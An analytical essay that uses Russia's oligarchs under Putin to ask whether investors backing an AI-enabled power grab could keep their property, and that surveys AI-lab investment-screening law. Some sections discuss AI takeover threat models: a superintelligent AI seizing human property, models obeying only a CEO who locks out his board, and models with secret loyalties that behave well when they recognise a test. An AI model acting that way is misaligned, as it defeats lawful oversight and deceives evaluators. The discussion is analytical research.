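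Historians and economists disagree about whether the oligarchs looted Russia or rebuilt its industry. Braguinsky suggests in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* that this is partly because earlier samples were small. Hoffman wrote about only six oligarchs, and Guriev and Rachinsky studied 22 groups. Braguinsky's own sample of 296 business leaders contains both former Soviet officials and managers and a very different group of younger, better-educated outsiders, who had fewer connections in the old state apparatus. Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Gusinsky were all outsiders.

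### Putin's terms

After Yeltsin made Vladimir Putin prime minister in August 1999, Berezovsky helped create Unity, a party that backed Putin, while ORT harshly attacked Unity's main rivals, Moscow's mayor and a former prime minister. Unity won 23% of the vote that December. Yeltsin resigned on 31 December, and Putin won the presidential election in March 2000. The war in Chechnya also contributed greatly to Putin's popularity, so he might well have succeeded without Berezovsky's help.

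NTV had been much more critical of Putin and the war. In June 2000 prosecutors arrested Gusinsky. While facing charges, he signed an agreement to sell his media company to Gazprom. The agreement included a promise that the authorities would drop the case. He went abroad and said he had signed under duress, but Gazprom took over NTV in April 2001.

On 28 July 2000, Putin met leading businessmen at the Kremlin. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, he offered to respect their property and not reopen the privatisations of the 1990s if they paid their taxes and didn't use their political power against him. Neither side could put this agreement in writing or enforce it in court, but a week later 57% of Russians had heard of it.

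Berezovsky lost his influence over ORT soon afterwards. The channel had criticised Putin's handling of the Kursk submarine disaster that August. Berezovsky left Russia and sold his shares to Roman Abramovich, his former junior partner, who left the state in control of the channel. Berezovsky later claimed that Abramovich had passed on threats from the Kremlin, but in 2012 a London judge rejected that claim and called Berezovsky an unreliable witness.

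Khodorkovsky, who ran Yukos, tested the agreement in 2003 by openly criticising corruption in Putin's administration and funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October. Tax officials then presented Yukos with enormous bills, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its main oil-producing subsidiary to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until December 2013.

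The seven bankers on Berezovsky's list, together with Abramovich, had very different fates:

| Person | Main assets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Berezovsky | Sibneft, part of ORT | Went into exile in 2000 and sold his Russian assets |
| Gusinsky | NTV | Went into exile in 2000 and lost NTV in 2001 |
| Khodorkovsky | Yukos | Spent ten years in prison and lost Yukos |
| Alexander Smolensky | A large bank | Lost the bank after the 1998 financial crisis |
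| Potanin | Norilsk Nickel | Stayed rich and avoided opposition politics |
| Mikhail Fridman and Pyotr Aven | Alfa Bank | Stayed rich, but came under Western sanctions in 2022 |
| Abramovich | Sibneft | Sold it to Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion |

### Why Putin could do without them

Putin's control of the police, prosecutors and courts is the most direct explanation for his power over the oligarchs, but Yeltsin had most of the same formal powers and chose not to use them against the bankers. When men working for his security chief, Alexander Korzhakov, detained two campaign workers with cash in 1996, Yeltsin sided with the campaign and dismissed Korzhakov the next day. Yeltsin was ill, unpopular and in the middle of an election, while Putin was healthy and popular, had run the main security service, and had already won his election when he moved against the oligarchs.

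The oligarchs' unpopularity made it easier for Putin to attack them and confiscate their property. In a July 2003 poll quoted by Guriev and Rachinsky, 88% of Russians said that all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77% wanted to revise the results of privatisation at least in part. But such hostility wasn't unique to Russia, so it can't fully explain the attacks. Treisman cites a survey of 28 countries in which 18.5% of Russians thought privatised companies should stay with their owners without any change, compared with only 13.3% of people in Hungary, where privatisation had been far less controversial. To carry out confiscations, a government also needed compliant courts.

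Putin might have found it harder to defeat the oligarchs one by one if they had acted together. Seventeen business leaders signed a letter protesting Gusinsky's arrest, but there was little resistance when he lost NTV. Putin's terms gave each oligarch a reason to stay quiet, because anyone who stayed out of the next fight could hope to keep his companies. Some could also profit by taking over a rival's assets.

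Higher oil revenue also made the oligarchs less useful to the government, which had badly needed $800 million from the bankers in 1995. The oil price more than doubled between 1998 and 2000 and rose much further over the next eight years. The oil companies that the oligarchs had bought through loans for shares raised their output by 62% between 1999 and 2003, and the taxes they paid helped the government manage without the oligarchs' loans. Gusinsky's arrest came too early in the boom for oil money to be the main cause, but the boom helped Russia absorb the capital flight and lost investment that followed the attack on Yukos.

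Finally, the assets could operate without the oligarchs who owned them. Rosneft could run Yukos's wells with the same engineers, and Gazprom could broadcast on NTV's frequencies even after many of the journalists left. Good management offered the oligarchs little protection, and it also made their firms more attractive to seize. In 2002, productivity grew about 8% faster at their firms than at firms with other private Russian owners.

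Guriev and Rachinsky contrast this with South Korea after Park Chung-hee took power in 1961. Park's government arrested business leaders and fined the country's richest man, but no large business group lost a significant part of its wealth. The owners remained useful because Park wanted them to build export industries, which the state couldn't easily do itself. He later gave the successful groups cheap loans.

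### Sanctions and wartime confiscations

After the Yukos case, Guriev and Rachinsky expected officials to demand more bribes and donations from the oligarchs, but thought outright expropriation would "probably remain just a threat". That forecast was reasonable for most of the next 17 years, but it no longer holds.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze many oligarchs' foreign assets. Some politicians hoped this would lead the oligarchs to press Putin to end the war, but they had no obvious way to do so. The banker Oleg Tinkov criticised the invasion and then sold his stake in his bank to Potanin for what Tinkov said was 3% of its value. Sanctions also left the oligarchs with fewer safe places to move their money, which made them more dependent on the Kremlin.

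The state has since taken businesses worth an estimated 6.5 trillion roubles, or about $90 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). The largest seizure was from Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the farming company Rusagro, who had been in detention since March 2025. He had never been a prominent opponent of Putin and attended a meeting with him at the Kremlin on the day of the invasion.

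The law firm NSP counted 54 anti-corruption suits to seize assets in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025 and 13 in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026). The value of seizures fell to 980 billion roubles from about 2 trillion in the same months of 2025. One of the firm's partners attributed the fall to the state having already taken many of the largest companies.

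Businesses are also paying the government directly. Meduza's *Putin reportedly asked Russian business leaders to help fund the war* (2026) puts the "voluntary" contributions expected in 2026 at 471 billion roubles, a record. Most of the money collected by August came after a closed meeting in March at which Putin reportedly asked businessmen to help pay for the war. The Kremlin denied that he had asked, but said he welcomed the idea. According to *Cum își micșorează Rusia deficitul bugetar* (Ionescu, 2026), donations from the richest Russians had covered more than 1% of the year's government spending by October.

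Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev asked whether Putin's early moves against the tycoons would reduce business's hold over the state or pass it to new winners. The wartime evidence points to new winners. The researcher Arnold Khachaturov estimates that more than 90% of confiscated assets end up with state companies or Putin's old friends, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NV's *No one is safe*. These owners depend on Putin even more than Yeltsin's bankers depended on Yeltsin, because Putin can take back what he gave them.

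### What independent courts would have changed

Oligarchs have done better in courts that Putin doesn't control. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had used Gusinsky's detention to force him to sell his company. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025. But neither Gusinsky nor the Yukos shareholders got their companies back, and Russia has refused to pay the award.

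Independent courts can protect a patron's property even when the patron loses influence. When Elon Musk quarrelled with Donald Trump, he risked losing government contracts, but Trump had no easy legal way to take SpaceX from him. Hungary is an intermediate case. Lajos Simicska, who had managed the finances of Viktor Orbán's party, broke with Orbán in 2015 and lost state business. He sold his companies after Orbán won again in 2018, but he didn't go to prison.

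Yeltsin's bankers never had reliable courts. Some benefited from this in 1995, when the bidders they excluded couldn't get the auctions overturned, but it left all of them exposed once a president turned against them. A patron in a country with strong courts starts out much safer. But a leader who seized power would have a strong reason to bring the courts under control, so a patron who financed the power grab could be helping to remove their own best protection.

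## Whether capital keeps bargaining power once AI is advanced

Putin could take Yukos from Khodorkovsky because the same engineers would pump the oil for a new owner. Advanced AI might let a ruler replace almost anyone that easily, and a wealthy patron would then have no bargaining power. But if machines do all the work, their owners could instead be the only people whose cooperation still matters. Economists and AI researchers have argued for both outcomes, mostly in essays written since 2024.

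Suppose Tern's chief executive has seized power with Ines Brandt's help, after promising to let her keep her data centres and a share of the profits. No court can now force the new ruler to honour that promise.

### When a ruler would keep a promise

Each year the ruler can either honour Brandt's claim or seize everything she has. The choice depends on three numbers:

- *s* is the one-off gain from seizing her assets.
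- *n* is the net value of her cooperation each year, after the ruler has paid her what she is owed.
- *d* is the weight the ruler puts on next year compared with this year. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

Honouring the claim brings the ruler *n* next year, which is worth *dn* today, then *n* the year after, which is worth *d*²*n*, and so on. These add up to *d*/(1 − *d*) × *n*. The ruler therefore keeps the promise while

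*d*/(1 − *d*) × *n* ≥ *s*

With *d* at 0.9, the fraction equals 9. Suppose seizure would bring in $10 billion. If Brandt's cooperation is worth $2 billion a year, the ruler would give up $18 billion by robbing her, so the promise holds. At $0.5 billion a year, the ruler would give up only $4.5 billion, so the promise fails. The break-even point is about $1.1 billion a year.

The formula doesn't include past help. That fits the case of Fritz Thyssen, who lost his property despite his early donations to Hitler. Greater wealth can even make a patron less safe. If an AI boom tripled the value of Brandt's assets to $30 billion while her cooperation was still worth $2 billion a year, the ruler would gain by seizing the assets.

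AI could lower *n* by running Brandt's data centres without her staff, designing replacements for the centres, or persuading the public without her television network. Each would give the ruler a substitute for her, as Cole did in the Shapley example.

The ruler can also put off the decision. While Brandt is worth $2 billion a year, a ruler who waits a year gets that $2 billion and can still seize the $10 billion afterwards. That is worth 0.9 × $12 billion, or $10.8 billion today, which is more than the $10 billion from seizing now. Once AI pushes her value below the break-even point, the ruler does better by taking everything.

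If Brandt foresees this, she will want to move her assets abroad while she is still useful. If the ruler expects her to do that, waiting is worth at most $1.8 billion, and the ruler should rob her immediately. The bargain could therefore collapse before AI has replaced any patrons, if it is widely believed that AI soon will.

### What made lenders trust the English government

Kings who borrowed money had the same problem as Tern's ruler, because nobody could make them repay. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of seventeenth-century England, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989) considered two ways a ruler can make a promise believable. The ruler can build a reputation for keeping promises, or accept rules that make promises hard to break. They found that reputation alone had seldom been enough.

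A reputation is worth less to a ruler once he can borrow from someone else. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances, and *n* had fallen in both cases.

War had a similar effect by lowering *d*, because a king who might not survive cared less about future loans. If Tern's ruler had a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year, the weight on next year would fall from 0.9 to 0.81. Brandt's $2 billion a year would then be worth about $8.5 billion in total, less than the $10 billion from seizure. Lenders are therefore at risk from a new dictator who fears being overthrown, unless the same danger makes their help much more valuable.

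The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, often used threats to borrow money. In 1604–05 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, supposedly for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast argue that people were willing to lend because the king had become much less able to cheat them.

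*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), however, describes critics who argue that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply after 1688. David Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, points out that most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have gained from a default because it would have let them cut land taxes. He argues that creditors were often well represented because they belonged to the Whig party's coalition, and that lenders' confidence depended on which party was in control. In France, one proposal in 1715 to limit royal power was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

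A parliament or board that can refuse a ruler's decisions protects a patron only if the people who control it share the patron's interests and have some hold over the ruler. Parliament had such a hold because it could grant or refuse taxes. A ruler with enough income from AI might not need anyone's consent to raise money.

### Why owners might become more powerful

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) makes the most direct case that capital will keep its power. "Capital" here includes data centres, factories and software as well as money. Like Rose Hadshar's argument, this one starts from the difficulty of turning money into skilled work today. For example, Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it.

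If AI removed that difficulty, people who were already rich would keep a permanent advantage over people with only their labour to sell. L Rudolf L expects this to make "existing powers more effective and entrenched".

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion from the economics of growth. They argue that capital and labour have historically complemented each other. A workshop with more hammers than hands gains little from another hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. This has helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%.

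Robots that need no workers would change this. An extra robot would stay useful no matter how many there already were, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. Wealth inequality would then grow, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. If two equal fortunes grew at 20% and 15% a year, the first would be more than eight times as large as the second after 50 years. Without heavy redistribution, Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with people who were among the richest at the transition, saved the most and invested for the long run, or with their heirs.

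These arguments are about owners as a class, but a patron needs to know what will happen to one owner. If Tern's ruler confiscated Brandt's data centres, capital's share of income wouldn't change, but the income from them would go to the ruler instead of Brandt.

Both essays also rely on the assumption that property rights will survive. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone would respect those rights indefinitely and "at limitless scale". He adds that the assumption is odd in an essay that recommends aggressive taxes on wealth. L Rudolf L argues that states treat people well partly because they need their work, and would have less reason to once AI did it. This creates a similar problem for the essay, because a state would have just as little need of a rich person whose only contribution was to own things.

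Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to cause destruction is another source of power. It might make a patron dangerous to rob even if nobody needs them. They offer this as a way for ordinary people to keep a say in government, but it could equally apply to a billionaire with a private fleet of drones.

### Whether robbing one owner would frighten the rest

Owners who have become useless could still keep their property if others fear that their own would be seized next. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that even AIs far more capable than people would have reason to leave human property alone, provided they could own property themselves. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

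His main example is Alaska. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, and they would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else's property would then look unsafe, and people would stop working and investing. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, he told AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

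The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected to Assadi that AIs that still did useful work could agree to rob only those who did none, and feel safe. Assadi replied that newer models would eventually make every AI obsolete, so an AI that helped to rob humans who did no useful work would be setting a precedent that others could later use against it.

Another approach is to keep owners useful. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that AIs and humans could both gain from many small exchanges. This is a repeated bargain with a positive *n*, but Assadi notes that it relies on AIs still wanting to buy human labour.

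Dwarkesh Patel makes a related case in the first essay of his series *Classical Liberal AGI*. Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly a fifth of their income to support older people, mostly strangers, because breaking the law or leaving the country would be worse. He expects AIs to accept human laws for similar reasons, as long as those laws aren't too burdensome. Humans also start with the chips, factories and power contracts, so an AI company that cooperated with them would grow faster than one that tried to build everything itself.

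This argument is reasonable for a world with many independent AIs, but a power grab would probably produce a different kind of world. An army of AIs that obeyed only Tern's ruler would have no property of its own to protect. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single agent can manage without all the others. He was thinking of one AI that rapidly outgrew the rest, and in early 2026 he put the chance of AI improving itself that explosively at 5% to 10%. A human ruler with an obedient AI workforce could be in much the same position without such an explosion.

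A ruler can also rob one person without abolishing property. Assadi's Russian example is a general confiscation, which alarms other owners far more than the arrest of a single tycoon who had meddled in politics. The fear of being next might be a better deterrent among the plotters. If four people shared power and each controlled some of the AI systems, the other three would have good reason to object when one of them was robbed.

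### A claim needs someone to enforce it

*On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen, argues against the idea that people who own shares in an AI company will one day be able to buy moons and galaxies with them. In his view, property has always depended on force. He calls property rights "entries in government databases that are already routinely ignored", and says the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they could. He expects a superintelligent AI to take humans' property in the same way. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property, but he sees no reason for them to respect humans' property too.

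Most of his essay is about AI that nobody controls, which would leave rulers and patrons equally helpless. But in one of his examples, the AI obeys only the chief executive, who can therefore ignore a dismissal. Brandt would be in the same position as the board, with a valid document and nobody to enforce it.

Shareholders might have influenced the AI earlier, while its developers were still deciding whom it should obey. But executives and engineers make that decision, and they could make it quickly. If a lab trained a new generation of models every three months, it would train four between annual shareholders' meetings, and an investor who learned of a change from the annual report would be too late to stop it.

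A patron must also be able to prove ownership. Shares exist as records, and AI makes convincing false records much easier to produce. A ruler who controlled the share register could delete Brandt's entry, or introduce so many new rules and competing documents that no judge could sort out her claim, and she might never be able to prove the theft.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, objected to Lermen's essay in the discussion beneath it. He argued that a chief executive couldn't secretly retrain a lab's models without replacing the alignment team, and would need help from officials and business leaders, perhaps including the lab's largest shareholders. These people might keep the existing system of money and property because they benefit from it. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, investors become trillionaires but still rank below "the tiny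 circle of people who actually control the AIs". A patron could therefore keep a fortune but have no power over the people in charge. Alexander thinks rule by oligarchs is unlikely in any case. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* calls it a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone.

### How new wealth could displace old wealth

Patrons could also lose their position without anyone breaking a promise. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares today's owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and industry needed enormous investment. They seemed well placed to dominate the new economy, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force.

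Land had been the main form of capital, but factories and railways grew much faster. Aristocrats could in principle have invested in everything, but most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders found hard to identify or buy into. Many industrialists started with a small loan and expanded out of their profits, so they didn't have to keep going back to investors. An AI lab that can pay for its next data centre from its revenue is in a similar position.

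Even if the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by only 1% in each round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is much larger, and that incumbents probably capture less than half of the new value. If their share halved every time, only 3% would be left after five rounds. Millidge still expects many of the owners to become far richer in absolute terms. But their bargaining power depends on whether a ruler could manage without them, which is easier when they own 3% of the economy than when they own all of it.

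Millidge also thinks investors have "relatively little control" over the businesses they own, because managers know far more about a company, and care more about it, than someone who holds shares in hundreds. He expects this gap to widen when AIs are the managers, since they would work faster than the owners could follow.

Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge about where new fortunes will come from. In the past, founders and early employees took a large part of the gains from new companies, which kept wealth from staying with the same families. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop, because the entrepreneurs will be AIs, and somebody will own them. Millidge expects AIs to build up capital of their own, in which case old owners would lose ground to them. If AIs remain property, old owners may keep their share, but only if they own the AIs or the chips that run them. The comparison with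 the aristocrats fits Brandt's freight business better than it fits Amazon, which already owns many chips and a stake in Anthropic.

### What could keep a patron useful or hard to rob

Some safeguards raise *n*, the yearly cost to the ruler of losing a patron's cooperation, while others reduce *s*, the gain from seizure. Suppose AI has cut Brandt's value to $0.5 billion a year, so that the ruler would now gain by robbing her:

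| Safeguard | *n* ($ billion) | *s* ($ billion) | 9 × *n* | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | No |
| Three similar patrons would also stop cooperating | 2 | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| Brandt would help a rival lab, costing the ruler another $1 billion a year | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Courts would return her assets half the time | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | No, but only just |
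| She can disable most of the machines, leaving $4 billion to seize | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Yes, but only just |

Solidarity among patrons works very well in this example, but it is hard to organise, as Russia's oligarchs found under Putin. Rival labs are useful only until the ruler absorbs them or cuts off their supply of chips. Courts offer limited help even when they work, and a successful power grab would probably weaken them.

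Control of the hardware is the safeguard that depends least on other people. The Epoch AI essay *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks several ways of sharing AI wealth with citizens by how much control each would give them. Cash payments from the state would give the least, shares held by a public fund would give more, and shares that people own themselves would give more still. Citizens would have the most control if each owned machines with a "kill switch" that let the owner direct them, shut them down or destroy them.

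Patrons' claims can be ranked on the same scale. A ruler's promise of future payments is as weak as the cash payment. Non-voting shares in a lab are somewhat stronger, and a data centre that only its owner can switch on is the strongest. Trammell and Ho worry that payments without control would depend on "the equilibrium of a carefully constructed game among the wealthy", which a shock could upset. But they note that developed countries already support many people whose work has little market value, including the elderly and disabled, so such a system could last.

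A ruler may not believe a data centre owner's threat to use a kill switch, because destroying the data centre would hurt the owner too. The ruler could also arrest the owner, or have an AI hacker remove the switch before seizing the building. Even a lawful government would have good reason to ban privately held switches on important infrastructure. A patron has the best chance of installing one early, while the lab still needs the capacity badly enough to accept it.

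### Evidence that would favour each side

Contracts may give the earliest evidence of whether capital is keeping its bargaining power. It is if labs whose AI does most of their research still grant suppliers vetoes, board seats or control of hardware, and it probably isn't if suppliers settle for payment alone even when capacity is scarce. Microsoft has already traded some of its power to obstruct OpenAI for more certain income, but it did so while OpenAI still relied on human researchers and had more and more suppliers to choose from.

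Assadi's argument could be tested by what happens to other owners' borrowing costs after a government seizes one company's data centres. If their interest rates rose sharply, or they stopped building, the fear of being next would be real and expensive for the government. If lenders carried on as before, a ruler could seize patrons' assets one at a time.

After several years of growth driven mainly by AI, researchers could help decide between Millidge's view and that of Trammell and Patel by measuring what share of the world's wealth belonged to those who had been richest at the start. A rising share would support Trammell and Patel, while a falling share would support Millidge unless taxes explained the fall. The support for Millidge would be stronger if most of the lost share had gone to AIs or to companies founded since the start.

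Labs could test Lermen's point about enforcement now by putting models in a realistic simulation in which the board lawfully dismisses the chief executive, who then orders the models to lock the directors out. If the models reliably obeyed the board, shareholders' rights would have some force inside the lab, but if they sided with the chief executive, those rights would still depend on human staff or the police. Obeying the board would be weaker evidence than disobeying it, because a model with a secret loyalty might recognise the test and behave well until the dismissal was real.

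## Whether law can detect and block an outside patron

A kill switch might protect a patron from a ruler, but protecting everyone else requires someone to notice a dangerous alliance early, while the courts still work and the plotter still needs help. Several existing laws require investors to identify themselves or ask permission. But legislators wrote them to guard military secrets, preserve competition or inform shareholders, and a patron could help a power grab without triggering any of them.

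### What the United States can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block the deal or make the buyer sell.

CFIUS can review any investment that gives a foreigner *control* of an American business, meaning the power to decide important matters, even without a majority of the shares. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with 30% of a company and two seats on its board.

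CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which probably include the frontier labs. But the investor must also get at least one of the following rights, according to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) and the rules it summarises:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
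- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

CFIUS's power to review a foreign investment doesn't depend on the amount of money. A foreign fund could pay Tern $10 billion for non-voting shares, and if it got no board seat and no technical briefings, CFIUS would probably have no power to review the purchase. This rule makes sense if the worry is that a foreign government will steal a model or give orders to the lab's managers. It works less well for a patron whose influence comes from the lab's need for another $10 billion next year.

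CFIUS can review arrangements designed to avoid its review, as well as later changes in an investor's rights, according to a summary of the law on GovInfo. When it is reviewing a fund's investment, it may also demand details of everyone who put money into the fund, even entirely passive investors (Covington, 2023). However, most notifications are voluntary. A fund that belongs to a foreign government generally has to give advance notice only if it is buying at least 25% of the votes in a lab, or if the lab has certain export-controlled technology. CFIUS can investigate unreported deals, but it has to find out about them first.

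### Gulf money in the labs

Investors from the Gulf states have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The most active is MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) and Enterprise DNA (2026) describe its largest recent deals. Fortune (2026) lists Qatar's sovereign fund among Anthropic's backers, and Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026) covers Gulf investment in xAI.

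| Lab | Gulf investors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, in 2025 and as a co-leader of the March 2026 round |
| Anthropic | MGX, as a co-leader of the February 2026 round and again in May; the Qatar Investment Authority |
| xAI | Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund backs, and MGX in early 2026; the Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding in December 2024 |

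The exact percentages and the investors' contractual rights are mostly not public, but the stakes seem to be small. Before the February round, MGX was negotiating to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Even $900 million would have been 3% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised, and a far smaller part of the company. Humain put $3 billion into xAI and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Its shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged at a combined value of $1.25 trillion. If those shares were still worth $3 billion, Humain had about 0.24% of SpaceX, and even less of the vote because Musk held shares with ten votes each.

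Stakes this small give no control, so CFIUS could review them only if they came with a board role, technical access or a part in decisions.

The Gulf states may get more leverage from data centres than from shares. OpenAI and several partners are working with the Emirati company G42 on a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses, so it has no authority over an American lab that rents machines abroad. The American government can instead influence the campus through export licences for its chips, the first of which arrived in May 2026.

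### Amodei's case for taking the money

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei accepted the investment would "enrich dictators" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. A year earlier, Anthropic had reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy some of its shares.

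Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that more than $100 billion was available in the Gulf, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not Thrilled About It* also quotes him as wanting a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", so that the investors would gain no leverage. According to WIRED, he still opposed building large training clusters there because that would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments.

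Someone who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its competitors has a good reason to accept this argument, because a lab that falls behind has less influence over how others behave. But according to WIRED, Amodei conceded that the prospect of money in future rounds could give the investors some soft power. He proposed seeing how much the company could raise without making concessions, and refusing if the investors asked for more.

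CFIUS usually can't review a purely financial investment, so if an investor later used its soft power, the public would be relying on Anthropic to resist it. Anthropic's stock market listing has reduced that risk and weakened the original case for taking Gulf money, because the company can now raise money from many other investors.

### When the patron's ally is the president

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) answers to the president, so it is a poor safeguard against the president's own backers. The press reported that an Emirati-backed fund had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Senators then had to ask the Treasury secretary to confirm that CFIUS would examine the deal. Their letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, shows that reporters found the deal before Congress had heard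 anything from the officials responsible, but it is not evidence that the purchase bought any favours.

Democrats in Congress also asked for a full review of the $24 billion that Saudi, Emirati and Qatari funds were contributing to Paramount's takeover of CNN's parent company (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). According to press reports in December 2025, Paramount told investors that the deal was outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because the funds had given up governance rights. A passive structure can thus keep even a very large investment from review.

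The US government is making it easier for familiar foreign investors to get approval. A fast track for them was still a pilot in September 2026 and should start in early 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). It is meant to attract investors from allied countries, including sovereign funds (Pillsbury). CFIUS will question investors in detail before they propose a particular deal. Officials could learn more this way about frequent investors such as MGX, but the fast track also puts pressure on officials to approve each investment quickly.

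### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British investors as well as foreign ones. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain work in Britain in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. A purchase that needs approval is legally void without it. The government can also review a smaller purchase if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy.

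In June 2026 the EU adopted a stronger screening law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386*, which obliges every member state to screen foreign investments in several fields, including the most capable general-purpose AI models. It excludes purchases "intended purely for financial investment", but its preamble recognises that an investor can influence a company through contracts and "leverage resulting from supplier relationships" as well as votes. The regulation also defines *beneficial owner* broadly enough to include a person for whom the official investor is only a front.

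| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money | Foreign | Anyone's | Foreign, including through European subsidiaries |
| Smaller stakes covered | Those with a board role, technical access or a part in decisions | Those that give material influence | Those that give real influence over management |
| Purely financial stakes | Mostly outside | Mostly outside, up to 25% | Outside |
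| Position in late 2026 | In force | In force | Applies from 17 January 2028 |

The EU's wording comes closest to describing how a cloud company could influence a lab. But Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) says it is still unclear how the law will treat minority stakes, though the European Commission has promised guidance. National governments will make the decisions, and the Commission can only advise them. A government allied with the patron could ignore that advice, but it would have to explain why.

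### American money

CFIUS has no power over an American who invests in an American lab. Other laws apply, but each addresses a narrower issue than whether the investor is dangerous.

**Merger review** is about competition. Buyers must notify the federal competition authorities before acquiring voting shares worth more than about $134 million, then usually wait 30 days. Stakes of up to 10% held purely as an investment are exempt, and so are non-voting shares until the owner converts them into voting ones. The authorities can still challenge a purchase that didn't need notice, but they would have to show that it harmed competition, and a freight billionaire who buys into an AI lab probably doesn't harm it.

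**Securities law** requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it within days, and people who act together count as one owner. Investors who want to influence the company must also disclose where their money came from and what they plan to do. The rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, such as Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

Investors' published accounts sometimes disclose their investments in AI companies, but a private billionaire doesn't publish accounts. Amazon's quarterly report describes its Anthropic notes, and Cape Fear Advisors found an investment fund that disclosed $134 million of exposure to Anthropic through an intermediary company, about 18% of the fund's assets.

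**Beneficial-ownership reporting** was meant to reveal the people behind anonymous companies. A 2021 law required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury exempted all American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information Americans already provided, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The law firm Butler Snow thinks the matter may not be settled.

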